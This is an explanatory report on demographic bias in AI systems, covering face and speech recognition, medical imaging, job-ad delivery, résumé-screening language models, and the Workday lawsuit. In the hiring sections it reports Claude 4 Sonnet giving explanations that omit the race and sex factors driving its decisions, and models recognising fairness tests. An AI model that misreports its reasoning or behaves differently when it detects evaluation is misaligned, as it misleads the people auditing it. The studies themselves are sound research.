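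Oregon stopped using its screening algorithm in 2022 after concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families. PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* reports that the state had also paused a model for deciding when foster children could go home, because the data were inadequate. However, StateScoop listed Oregon among the users of predictive models in December 2025, without naming a tool. California's social services department abandoned its plans for a statewide tool, partly because of concerns about racial equity, but some counties use their own.

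## Face recognition, speech recognition and medical models that work less well for women and children

Face recognition, speech recognition and medical image models are meant to give a correct answer, such as the identity of a traveller at an airport gate, the word a child said or whether a heart is enlarged. They don't rate people's risk, as child protection models do, but they can still discriminate by failing more often for some people. A missed face match can lock someone out of an account, and a false match can bring in the police. A misheard command can leave a disabled child unable to use a program, and a misread X-ray can lead to needless tests or an untreated illness.

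### Gender Shades

The best-known study of unequal accuracy is *Gender Shades*, by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018). It tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a person is a woman or a man. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing collection of test photographs and 86.2% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They sorted the portraits by sex and by skin tone, using a scale that dermatologists use to classify skin tone.

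All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. IBM's product misidentified the sex of 34.7% of them, compared with 12.0% of darker-skinned men, 7.1% of lighter-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. A test that compared only women with men would have understated this intersectional bias.

Microsoft, whose product was among the three, quickly and dramatically improved its results for Black women by balancing its data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. That is good evidence that better data can help. But the 2018 error rates measure how often software guesses someone's sex wrongly, so they do not show how often it confuses one woman with another.

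### False matches between women

Face recognition software turns each face into a set of numbers, as age-estimation software does, and then calculates how similar two sets are. If the similarity is above a threshold, the software reports a match. In verification, it compares, for example, a traveller's face with the photograph in her passport. In identification, it compares her face with those of people on a list, such as customers banned from a shop.

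Face recognition software can miss a match between two photographs of the same person, or it can falsely match two different people. Patrick Grother, who runs such tests at the US standards agency NIST, has said that a missed match in verification may be only an inconvenience that a second attempt fixes. A false match in a search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

NIST sets each face recognition product's threshold so that about one comparison in 33,000 overall produces a false match. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, it then calculates the false match rate for each group by comparing people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. The Federation of American Scientists calculated that the ten best products in the March 2025 results falsely matched women about 4.6 times as often as men. The products also falsely matched people over 65 about 2.9 times as often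 as people aged 20 to 35.

The differences are much larger when sex, age and origin combine. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from June, gives results for a product submitted in 2023. The product falsely matched about one pair in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, but one in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65.

Other researchers using different photographs have also found more false matches for women than for men. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports that women's false match rate was 1.7 to 2.7 times men's on one set of real faces. The NIST figures for narrow groups are less certain because small groups give noisy estimates, cameras and lighting differ between countries, and a visa photograph filed under the wrong name can look like a false match. The chief scientist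 of one face recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists that racial gaps in practice are closer to a factor of 1.5, but this figure is unpublished and comes from a supplier.

A low false match rate can still produce many false matches in a search, because every person on the list is another chance of error. If the software compares a face with N people, the chance of at least one false match is

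1 − (1 − false match rate)^N

If a shop's list contains 100 young Kenyan women and the false match rate is one in 200, another young Kenyan woman who walks in has a 39% chance of matching somebody on it. For a Polish man and a list of 100 Polish men, at a rate of one in 16,000, the chance is 0.6%. The shop could raise the match threshold to protect the woman, but the software would then miss more people who are on the list. Her risk would also be lower if the list included people from other groups instead of only young Kenyan women.

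The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in its stores from 2012 to 2020. Its staff confronted customers whom the software had wrongly matched with suspected shoplifters, and they searched an 11-year-old girl. US regulators later banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking after a false match, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine wrongful arrests linked to face recognition that had been documented in the US by March 2026.

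Any officer who compared Woodruff with the footage could have seen the mistake, so the software was only partly to blame. But human checks are unreliable even when officers look. People find it harder to tell apart faces from racial groups other than their own, and they tend to misjudge the same pairs of faces that the software gets wrong.

Unequal training data probably explain part of the gap in face recognition accuracy between women and men. One influential early collection of face photos was 77.5% men. But some experiments with balanced data still produced unequal results. Long hair that covers part of the face may also contribute. Some companies reduced the relative gaps between groups within two or three years of their first NIST test, while at others the gaps stayed the same or grew.

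Face recognition has become much more accurate overall. At the NIST threshold, the best product in January 2025 missed about one true match in 800. As errors become rarer, a 4.6-fold gap in error rates affects fewer people, and it may hardly matter for unlocking a phone. It still matters for searches with poor photographs, where both missed matches and false matches are far more common.

### Children's faces

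Children are harder to recognise because their faces grow. Singh and Schuckers, in *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition*, used photographs of children aged 3 to 18, taken every six months for up to eight years in steady indoor light. They compared each child's first photograph with later ones, using a threshold at which the software mistakes 1 in 1,000 pairs of different people for the same person.

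| Time since the first photograph | Children in the test | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 323 | 98.5% |
| 4 years | 199 | 95.7% |
| 6 years | 146 | 87.2% |
| 8 years | 126 | 71.3% |

After eight years the software rejected more than a quarter of true matches. It performed slightly better overall for girls than for boys (95.8% against 94.9%). The test covered only one freely available program, and commercial products may do better.

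Grother reports a similar pattern in a search among 1.6 million border photographs. One commercial product missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys ten years after they were first photographed as young teenagers. It was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60. Some other products did much better, so a border agency can reduce the problem by choosing a more accurate one.

Face recognition software is also worse at telling young children apart. Apple warns that the chance of a stranger unlocking a phone with Face ID is higher for children under 13, because their features may not have fully developed. A stricter threshold would reduce these false matches but also reject more true ones. When Singh and Schuckers cut the permitted rate of false matches to a tenth of its previous level, the share of true matches accepted fell from 95.5% to 82.3% across all time gaps. Children's faces change faster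 than adults' faces, so a threshold that suits adults can strike a poor balance between the two errors for children.

### Migrants whom the camera does not recognise

Until January 2025, migrants at the US–Mexico border booked appointments with border officials through a phone app called CBP One, which checked their faces. Biometric Update's *DHS biometrics collected from migrant kids could solve FRT training dataset shortfalls* mentions allegations that the app could not recognise people with darker skin. Someone whom it repeatedly failed to recognise could not simply switch to another method, and risked losing access to the appointment. The allegations do not include failure rates by skin tone, so they do not show how common the problem was.

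*Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* (Lorch and Streitbörger, 2026) describes how a delivery company locked a Black courier out of his work account after a biometric identity check failed to recognise him. It attributes such failures to the small number of people from marginalised groups in the training data. That may be right, but NIST points to poor photographs as another cause of missed matches. Bad lighting can hide the features that the software needs in a photograph of a dark-skinned person. A camera set at the wrong height for a very short person photographs the face at an angle, which could also affect children at an airport gate. Better lighting or an adjustable camera would solve these problems without new training data.

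In both cases the harm depended on what happened after the failed check. A courier loses a few minutes if he can call someone and show an identity card, but he loses his income if the company treats the failure as evidence that someone else is using his account.

### Children's speech

Researchers measure speech recognition by the word error rate, which *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026) defines as

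(substitutions + insertions + deletions) / words spoken × 100

If a child says "I want the red block" and the software writes "I want to read a block", it has replaced two words and added one. That makes three errors for five spoken words, an error rate of 60%. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds many words.

The figures for children vary widely. The two comparisons with adults below come from a review, *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025), and the Dutch results come from *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026).

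| Recordings | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| One collection, children aged 3 to 5 | 12% | 18% |
| Head-mounted cameras in American homes | 30–37% | 21–111% |
| Dutch children, little noise | not compared | 5–24% |
| Dutch children, noisy and harder recordings | not compared | 70–111% |

In the American homes, the software did worse the younger the child was. The Dutch results show that the effects of noise and reading mistakes can be even larger than the gap between children and adults in the first collection. A supplier that tests its product on clear recordings of fluent ten-year-olds could therefore report a low error rate for software that fails in a noisy classroom.

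Speech recognition software trained mostly on adult speech has few examples of the sounds children make. A child's vocal tract is shorter than an adult's, so its formants, the frequencies that the throat and mouth amplify, are higher. Formants help listeners tell vowels apart, and they shift as the child grows. Children also pronounce the same word less consistently than adults do.

Age can mask the factors that actually produce speech recognition errors in children, such as pronunciation ability, according to *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025). *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) found higher error rates among children with more severe autism symptoms, both below and above the age of eight. At the same level of severity, the two age groups had similar error rates. An average for all eight-year-olds would therefore hide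 the higher error rates of those with more severe symptoms.

For some disabled children, speech recognition is the main way to use a computer. *Voice-Controlled Scratch* describes a tool that lets children who have difficulty with a mouse or keyboard build programs by voice. But speech recognition can work especially poorly for the children who need it most. Up to 78% of children with cerebral palsy have slurred or slow speech, which can reduce accuracy to between 50% and 60%.

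Recordings of children's speech for training speech recognition software are scarce, partly because they are difficult to collect. A parent has to agree, a microphone at home also records the rest of the family, and someone has to transcribe words that even adults may struggle to make out. One study of toddlers in *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* had 25 hours of speech, all from two children.

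Extra training on children's speech helps only up to a point. The toddler model was trained first on adults, then on children aged 8 to 10, and finally on toddlers, but it still got 60% of individual speech sounds wrong. *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* reports that models with extra training for children consistently make more errors than models optimised for adults. Improving a model for everybody does not necessarily narrow the gap either. The method in *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization* cut error rates by about four to six percentage points for both children and adults, so children's error rates fell but remained higher than adults'.

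Developers can also make a product more tolerant of errors. A voice-controlled program has a limited set of commands, so it can match a garbled transcript to the command that sounds most like it. A reading app can compare the transcript with the text on the page and accept only close matches. *Transcribing Children's Speech* found that this check picked out reliable transcripts with a precision of at least 99.3%, even for a model with a word error rate of 70%. But the check mostly selects fluent reading, so it is less useful for children who stumble.

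### Medical models trained on adults

The public data sets that researchers use to train medical imaging models include very few children. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 180 of these data sets. In the 117 with enough information about age, 4,558 of 489,743 patients were children, or less than 1%, whereas children accounted for about 4% of imaging examinations in seven US healthcare systems.

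Even that might be too few, because a newborn and a 15-year-old differ far more than two adults usually do. A June 2026 review, *Current State and Future of Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Interventional Radiology*, notes that even large groups of young patients become small once researchers divide them by age, weight and disease. Doctors also use less radiation on children, which makes the images noisier than the ones that models for adults are trained on.

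Only 17% of the medical AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration are labelled for use on children. Doctors may use an adult device on a child when nothing else is available. To test what could happen, Erdman and colleagues trained models on four collections of mostly adult chest X-rays to detect enlarged hearts. They then ran the models on X-rays of healthy children aged up to ten from a hospital in Vietnam, so any detection was a false positive.

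A healthy child's heart takes up more of the chest than a healthy adult's. The chest X-ray models had not learned this, and their false positive rates rose steadily as the children's age fell (correlation −0.93). The rates showed no consistent pattern by age in healthy adults. All the children's X-rays came from one hospital, so differences between hospitals cannot easily explain the trend. Adjusting the contrast of the images did not remove it. A doctor who trusted such a model might send a healthy toddler for further heart tests.

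The opposite error leads to a missed diagnosis. Suppose a model learns mainly from men and flags hearts above a fixed size. Women's hearts are smaller on average, so a woman's heart could be enlarged for her and still fall below the limit. The overall results might hide the problem. If a test set contained 800 men and 200 women with the disease, and the model found 90% of the men's cases but only 60% of the women's, it would find 84% overall. A hospital that saw only the 84% would not know that the model missed two in five women who were ill. (Language models can also describe women and men unequally in care notes, a problem that the section on chatbots covers.)

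### Collecting more data, and who pays for it

Collecting more data from women and children is the obvious remedy, and Microsoft's improvement after *Gender Shades* shows that it can work. However, the people whose data would help most are often the least able to refuse to provide it.

In August 2024, MIT Technology Review reported that the US Department of Homeland Security planned to photograph migrant children, "down to the infant", to improve face recognition. It attributed the plan to John Boyd, an official in the department's biometrics office. The department denied this in a statement to PetaPixel (*Homeland Security Plans to Scan Migrant Children's Faces to Train AI*, 2024), saying that it did not collect facial images from children under 14 and had no current plans to do so, even for research. NBC 7 San Diego corrected its story accordingly. There is therefore no good evidence that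 the department collected such images, but the reported plan shows that closing the data gap could involve photographing migrant children.

Police in New Delhi have used face recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and the technology has helped to identify refugee children separated from their families. Software that could recognise a child after six or eight years would do this better, but it would also make it easier to track a child who did not want to be found by the authorities.

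Consent is the main difficulty. A baby cannot give it, and parents who are asking a government for protection may not feel free to refuse when an official asks to photograph their child. Officials can also keep the data after the original purpose has ended. The US keeps the entry photographs of non-citizens for 75 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so a photograph of a five-year-old could remain on file until she is 80. Biometric Update reports that DNA taken from migrants at the border has added more than a million profiles to law enforcement databases since January 2020. A family could reasonably fear that photographs taken for research would end up in those databases too.

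The gain in accuracy would also be uncertain, because balanced data do not always produce equal results. Compulsory collection from refugee children is therefore hard to justify when less intrusive measures are available. Testing needs far less data than training. Singh and Schuckers found the decline over eight years using data from a few hundred children, few enough to recruit with proper consent.

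Computer-generated faces could replace some real ones in face recognition tests. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* ranked ethnic groups by their false match rates on computer-generated faces, then repeated the ranking on real faces. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.75 with edited images and 0.57 with images resembling CCTV stills. The margin of error for the higher figure is wide, from 0.36 to 0.93, so computer-generated faces can give an early warning but cannot replace a final test on real people. The study also did not compare children of different ages.

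Medical researchers could start by keeping the patient ages they already have. Of the 180 data sets that Erdman and colleagues reviewed, 16 reused images from older public collections. Half of these 16 drew on collections that recorded patients' ages, but their creators left out the ages. Restoring them would let developers check their models on children without scanning or photographing anyone new. Hospitals also hold scans from children's ordinary treatment. Sharing these scans risks children's privacy, because a child with a rare disease may be easy to identify even without a name, but it avoids examining children only to collect data.

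For identity checks, an agency can ask families to replace a child's photograph every few years and delete the old one. In the test on growing children, comparing photographs taken two years apart instead of eight would have cut the share of true matches that were rejected from 29% to 1.5%. The agency can also let staff check other documents when face recognition fails, which would help a misrecognised migrant immediately, whatever the cause.

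## Choosing job applicants: evidence for and against bias against women

Software can keep a woman from getting a job by not showing her the advertisement or, once she applies, by ranking her résumé so low that nobody reads it. These errors are harder to count than false face matches because nobody knows for certain which applicant would have done the job best. Researchers therefore place similar advertisements or submit identical résumés and check whether the result depends on sex.

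The evidence of unequal treatment is strongest for advertisements. The evidence on résumés conflicts. Some systems favoured men, many chat models have favoured women, and a large test of 2026 models found no reliable difference.

### Advertisements that reach mostly one sex

Facebook holds an automatic auction each time it has space to show a user an advertisement. An employer can leave the audience open to all adults, but Facebook still decides which of them see the advertisement. It estimates how likely each user is to respond and ranks the competing advertisements roughly by

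value = bid × estimated chance of a click

A small difference in the estimates can produce a large difference in who sees the advertisement. Suppose a garage bids €1 per click for a mechanic's job, and Facebook estimates that 2% of men and 1.6% of women would click. The garage's bid is then worth 2 cents per man shown the advertisement and 1.6 cents per woman. If a rival's bid is worth 1.8 cents for everyone, Facebook shows the garage's advertisement to all of the men and none of the women. Real bids vary from user to user, so the split is rarely this complete.

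In a 2019 test, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job advertisements on Facebook, all aimed at the same audience. The people who saw the advertisements for lumber jobs were about 90% male, and those who saw the ones for supermarket cashiers were 85% female. In a 2021 UK test by the campaign group Global Witness, 96% of the people who saw an advertisement for mechanics were men, and 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses were women.

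To account for differences in qualifications, such as a possible shortage of women qualified as mechanics, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) advertised pairs of jobs with similar requirements. One pair was delivery driving for Domino's, whose drivers were mostly men, and for Instacart, which had many more women. Facebook showed the Instacart job to a larger share of women than the Domino's job. LinkedIn showed no such difference.

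Another explanation is the price of advertising to women. Lambrecht and Tucker found in 2019 that an advertisement for science and technology careers reached more men than women partly because other advertisers paid more to reach young women. Higher prices could reduce women's share of the audience for any job advertisement, but they can't explain why advertisements for nursery jobs reached almost only women.

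On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated by sex when showing job advertisements to Dutch users. A Dutch women's rights foundation had brought the case with Global Witness, according to the legal journal MediaLaws. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent this.

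France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. According to Kumararajah's *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability*, the watchdog gave Meta three months to outline corrective measures. Meta rejected the decision in November, as Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports. Neither body can fine the company.

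Both bodies called the discrimination indirect. But according to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, the French decision says that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", which sounds more like direct discrimination. The label matters because a company has more room to justify indirect discrimination. Meta could argue that showing people advertisements they are likely to click is a legitimate aim, but it would also have to show that any less harmful method would fail.

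After the US Justice Department sued Meta over housing advertisements, the company agreed to develop a new delivery system. Since 2023, that system has compared the people who have seen a housing advertisement with the whole eligible audience and adjusted delivery to reduce the differences between the two groups.

### Amazon's résumé model

In 2014 Amazon began building software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the software rated women unfairly for technical jobs. According to Jeffrey Dastin, the journalist who revealed the project in 2018, the software marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

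The model was trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, but a male majority alone need not produce a penalty for the word "women's". If recruiters had hired 10% of the men and 10% of the women, the word would have been equally common in successful and unsuccessful résumés, and a model trained to predict success would have had no statistical basis for marking it down. The penalty suggests that women had been less successful in the past, or that the model scored résumés higher if they resembled those of the men Amazon already employed.

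A simple example shows how the penalty could arise. Suppose 1% of successful résumés and 2% of unsuccessful ones contain the word. A model that treats each word as separate evidence would then halve an applicant's estimated odds of success if their résumé contained the word.

Amazon's engineers made the software ignore the terms they had found, but they could not rule out that it would use other proxies. The software also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017 and said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The case shows how a hiring model can learn to penalise women, but it does not show that any woman lost a job because of it. A counterfactual test that changed only the first name could have missed the problem, because the wording of the résumé would have stayed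 the same.

### Language models with opposite preferences

In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested three models that convert a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. They used more than 500 real résumés and more than 500 job descriptions from nine occupations, and changed the names on the résumés. Résumés with men's names did significantly better in 52% of the tests, and those with women's names did significantly better in 11%. The rest showed no significant difference. The percentages don't measure the size of the gaps.

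Rozado found a preference for women in 2025. He gave 22 chat models a job description and two résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which applicant was better qualified. The test covered 70 professions, and he swapped the names so that each résumé appeared with both. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and 58.9% when the résumés also stated the applicant's gender. When the models rated one résumé at a time, women scored very slightly higher than men.

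Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier test, reported in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, using real applications for teaching jobs in a large US school district. They found that language models' assessments moderately favoured women and racial minorities.

But other evidence shows that models still reproduce stereotypes that disadvantage women. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Guilbeault and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write tens of thousands of résumés for 54 occupations under men's and women's names. It made the women about a year and a half younger on average and gave them less experience. When it then rated the résumés, it favoured older men. A woman who lets a chatbot fill in missing details could therefore end up with a weaker résumé than a man, even if the employer's software treats identical résumés equally.

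Bano and Zowghi (2026) describe an exercise in which GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot recommended candidates for four software engineering roles, using 300 profiles. Both models favoured men, especially for senior posts. The pictures they generated of their preferred candidates also tended to show younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned people.

### How realistic details revived bias

Many tests give the model only a résumé, a short instruction and a reminder not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether the reminder still works when the instructions are more like an employer's. They took 111 real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names and pronouns, and asked models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash whether to interview each applicant.

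In the simple version, four reminders kept bias close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always favouring women over men and Black applicants over white ones. Most of the published figures concern race. The gaps between women and men followed the same pattern but were generally smaller.

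One possible cause of the preference for women and Black applicants was the language about diversity on Meta's careers page, which the models were given as context. Deleting that language made little difference, and the models also favoured these applicants when the context came from Palantir, a defence technology company. One of the four reminders even prohibited discrimination for or against historically disadvantaged groups. A preference for women is still sex discrimination, and a man who loses an interview because of it could have a legal claim.

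The racial gap in interview recommendations by the model Mistral Small was 2 points in the simple test and 11 points with realistic details. Part of this increase may have occurred because the model recommended 87% of applicants in the simple test but only 40% with realistic details. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few applicants are near the threshold, so even a strong preference changes few decisions. If the model's assessments follow a bell curve, a preference that produces an 11-point gap at 40% would produce a gap of about 6 points at 87%. The gap in the simple test was smaller than that, so the realistic details probably also strengthened the preference itself.

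The models' explanations of their decisions did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviews for Black and female applicants at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher than for white and male ones. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the applicant's race or sex, and none of its explanations mentioned either trait. It recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams" because her long experience in government IT was transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military. A recruiter who read only one of the two explanations would probably have found it reasonable.

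### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks then tried to stop the models from using sex and race at all. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space, and some traits, including sex, correspond roughly to a direction in that space. Their method finds that direction and moves every point to a neutral position along it.

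For sex, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on short invented texts about women and about men. At each layer, calculate the average activations for the women's texts, w, and for the men's texts, m.
2. Subtract m from w, divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, and scale the whole list to length 1. The result is the direction u.
3. Measure how far w and m lie along u, and take the midpoint, b.
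4. While the model reads a real résumé, replace every activation v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v · u is the position of the activation v along the direction u. Suppose activations have only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8), and the average position along u is 5 for women and 1 for men, so the midpoint is 3. A word in a woman's résumé has the activation (4, 3), so its position is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. The formula subtracts 1.8 times u, which gives (2.92, 1.56) and moves the position to 3. A word from a man's résumé would also end up at 3. The formula leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged, so in principle the model keeps the rest of its information about the applicant.

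Karvonen and Marks applied the same steps to race and edited both directions in every layer. The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The directions came from invented texts but also worked on real résumés, which suggests that the method did more than suppress particular names. It also reduced racial bias when the only clue to an applicant's race was membership of a college's alumni network.

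The repair had side effects, though. Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points on a general knowledge test, while two other models lost less than half a point. With realistic details, the share of applicants whom Gemma-3 12B recommended for interview also rose from 54% to 67%. Closing a gap between groups cannot by itself explain this 13-point rise, because if two equally large groups are 12 points apart and meet somewhere in between, the overall rate moves by at most 6 points. An employer who made this repair would have to check how it changed decisions about all applicants, and perhaps reset the threshold.

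The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, so Karvonen and Marks could edit only models with published weights. An employer who uses a commercial model over the internet would have to rely on the supplier to apply it. The study compared only women with men and Black applicants with white applicants. Age, pregnancy and disability would each need their own direction, and the method might not remove a disadvantage that affects only people with a combination of traits, such as older women.

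### A test of 2026 models

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, two with published weights (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three without (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra). The researchers put 40 names on each of 12 invented résumés, and did the same with loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients. Each name signalled the person's sex and whether they were Black, white, Hispanic or Asian. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, decided whether to accept them, or ranked four at a time.

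Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, covering women and three ethnic groups in three fields and three formats. Even if there were no bias, 36 independent comparisons would have an 84% chance of producing at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none was significant.

This is good evidence against a large, general bias in these models, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Vohra and Ravikiran report their tightest limits for Black and white applicants, not for women and men. They also checked whether women did better in ratings of job applications than in rankings. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.14 to 0.20. They analysed sex and ethnic group separately, so they could have missed a disadvantage for Hispanic women, for example.

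The result is also consistent with the tests that used realistic details. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal instructions with no company description, and the models shortlisted 56% of job applicants. Karvonen and Marks also found little bias in similarly simple conditions. A test of the newer models with an employer's full instructions and only a few interview places would be more informative.

### Why the studies disagree

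The studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing their results cannot isolate the effect of any one choice.

| Study | Task | Sign of sex | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Match résumé to job | Name | Men favoured more often |
| Rozado | Choose one of two | Name, sometimes stated gender | Women favoured |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | Write résumés, then rate them | Name | Older men favoured |
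| Karvonen and Marks | Interview or reject | Name and pronoun | Women favoured in realistic settings |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rate, accept or rank | Name | No reliable difference |

A forced choice can make a weak preference look strong. Rozado's models had to choose one of two applicants. They would have picked women 57% of the time if they had chosen at random in 86% of pairs and picked the woman because of her sex in the other 14%. If the same models rate applicants one at a time, a man and a woman with equal résumés can get the same score. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, and their models gave identical résumés the same rank every time. Real employers seldom receive identical résumés, but they often have to choose between nearly equal applicants, so a preference that only breaks ties can still determine who gets an interview.

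The order in which applicants are listed also affects the results. The models Rozado tested chose the first applicant 63.5% of the time, a larger effect than sex had. In the 2026 test, the first of four applicants gained 0.11 places on average, about as much as the largest effect of sex or ethnic group. If an audit always lists the man first, this effect could look like a preference for men. Employers can reduce the problem by running each comparison in several orders, which would also protect applicants from losing a job to chance.

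The type and age of the model may explain why the direction of the bias differs between studies. The models Wilson and Caliskan tested only measure how similar two texts are, while developers train chat models to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. That training may have overcorrected in women's favour, but none of these studies tested this directly. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2026 study of racial bias in which the direction reversed between older and newer models, so an audit of one version is weak evidence about the next.

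Models may also show less bias when they recognise a test. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested described the task as a fairness test 89% of the time when given one résumé under four names. But they also did so when the four copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so they may have been reacting to the identical text. When given a single application, they never described the task as a fairness test and still showed no reliable bias. Recognition therefore probably does not explain that result, unless the models recognised the test without mentioning it in their output.

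Mistakes in a study's design can create false evidence of bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black applicants seemed to score about a third of a standard deviation lower than white ones, but an error in assigning names had put Black names on weaker résumés. The gap almost disappeared when they compared the same résumés.

An audit can miss bias if it leaves out the requests a model refuses. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, found that one model refused requests about North Koreans about twice as often as requests about Americans. The study was about nationality, not hiring, but a hiring audit should also count how often a model refuses to assess women and how often it refuses to assess men.

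### Mobley v. Workday

All these studies use models in artificial settings. The best-known case about software that employers use is *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit against Workday, whose hiring software serves more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, has applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 and says he was rejected every time. He sued in February 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. The plaintiffs now also allege discrimination against women, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

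*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes one disputed feature of Workday's software, Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Workday says that employers can turn the feature off or ignore it, that they make all hiring decisions and that its technology looks only at qualifications. Even if that is true, qualifications can contain proxies for protected traits. In June 2026 the judge, Rita Lin, let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a sign of disability or illness. Penalizing such gaps could also affect mothers who have taken time off to care for children.

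The central legal question is whether a supplier can be liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring. US employment law mainly regulates employers, and New York City's audit law also requires those who use the software to test it. In July 2024 the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. But it allowed claims of disparate impact on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly handed part of their traditional hiring work to its software. Some job rejections had also come within an hour and outside business hours, which made automatic screening plausible.

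If this theory succeeds at trial, applicants could sue one supplier instead of hundreds of employers, many of whom may not know how the software works. The supplier would also have a strong reason to test its product before selling it. If the theory fails, applicants would have to show, for each employer, what the software did and how much recruiters relied on it. This court's decision would not bind other courts, but a ruling on appeal would bind federal courts in several western states.

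In May 2025 the court gave preliminary permission for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up this group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider group claims over race, sex, age and disability. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI features assessed most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026).

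Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most applicants for most jobs are unsuccessful. Suppose employers without the feature interview 10% of women and 10% of men, while those with it interview 8% of women and 12% of men. Employers would turn down 90% of women without the feature and 92% with it, so the women's accounts would sound much the same, even though the feature had reduced their interviews by a fifth. Detecting that would require interview rates for both sexes at both kinds of employer.

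The court will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. It will decide whether applicants can sue as groups, not whether the software discriminated.

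## What chatbots say to and about women, migrants and teenagers

People ask chatbots for advice on pay, health and school, and some care services use the same kind of model to summarise case notes. Researchers can test these uses for bias, as they do with hiring software, by changing only who is asking or whom the text is about.

A biased reply can insult or stereotype a group (representational harm) or leave someone with less money or care than they would otherwise get (allocational harm). There is much more evidence of representational harm than of allocational harm.

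### Exam answers and salary advice

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) looked for bias in three ways, using short descriptions called personas. These included male, female, migrant, expatriate, refugee and four ethnic groups.

In the first test, each model was told that it was a particular kind of person ("You are a migrant") and given 1,800 multiple-choice questions from 18 subjects. Only five of the 720 comparisons between personas showed a significant difference, although chance alone could have produced up to about 36. Two remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The personas therefore made no real difference to the scores.

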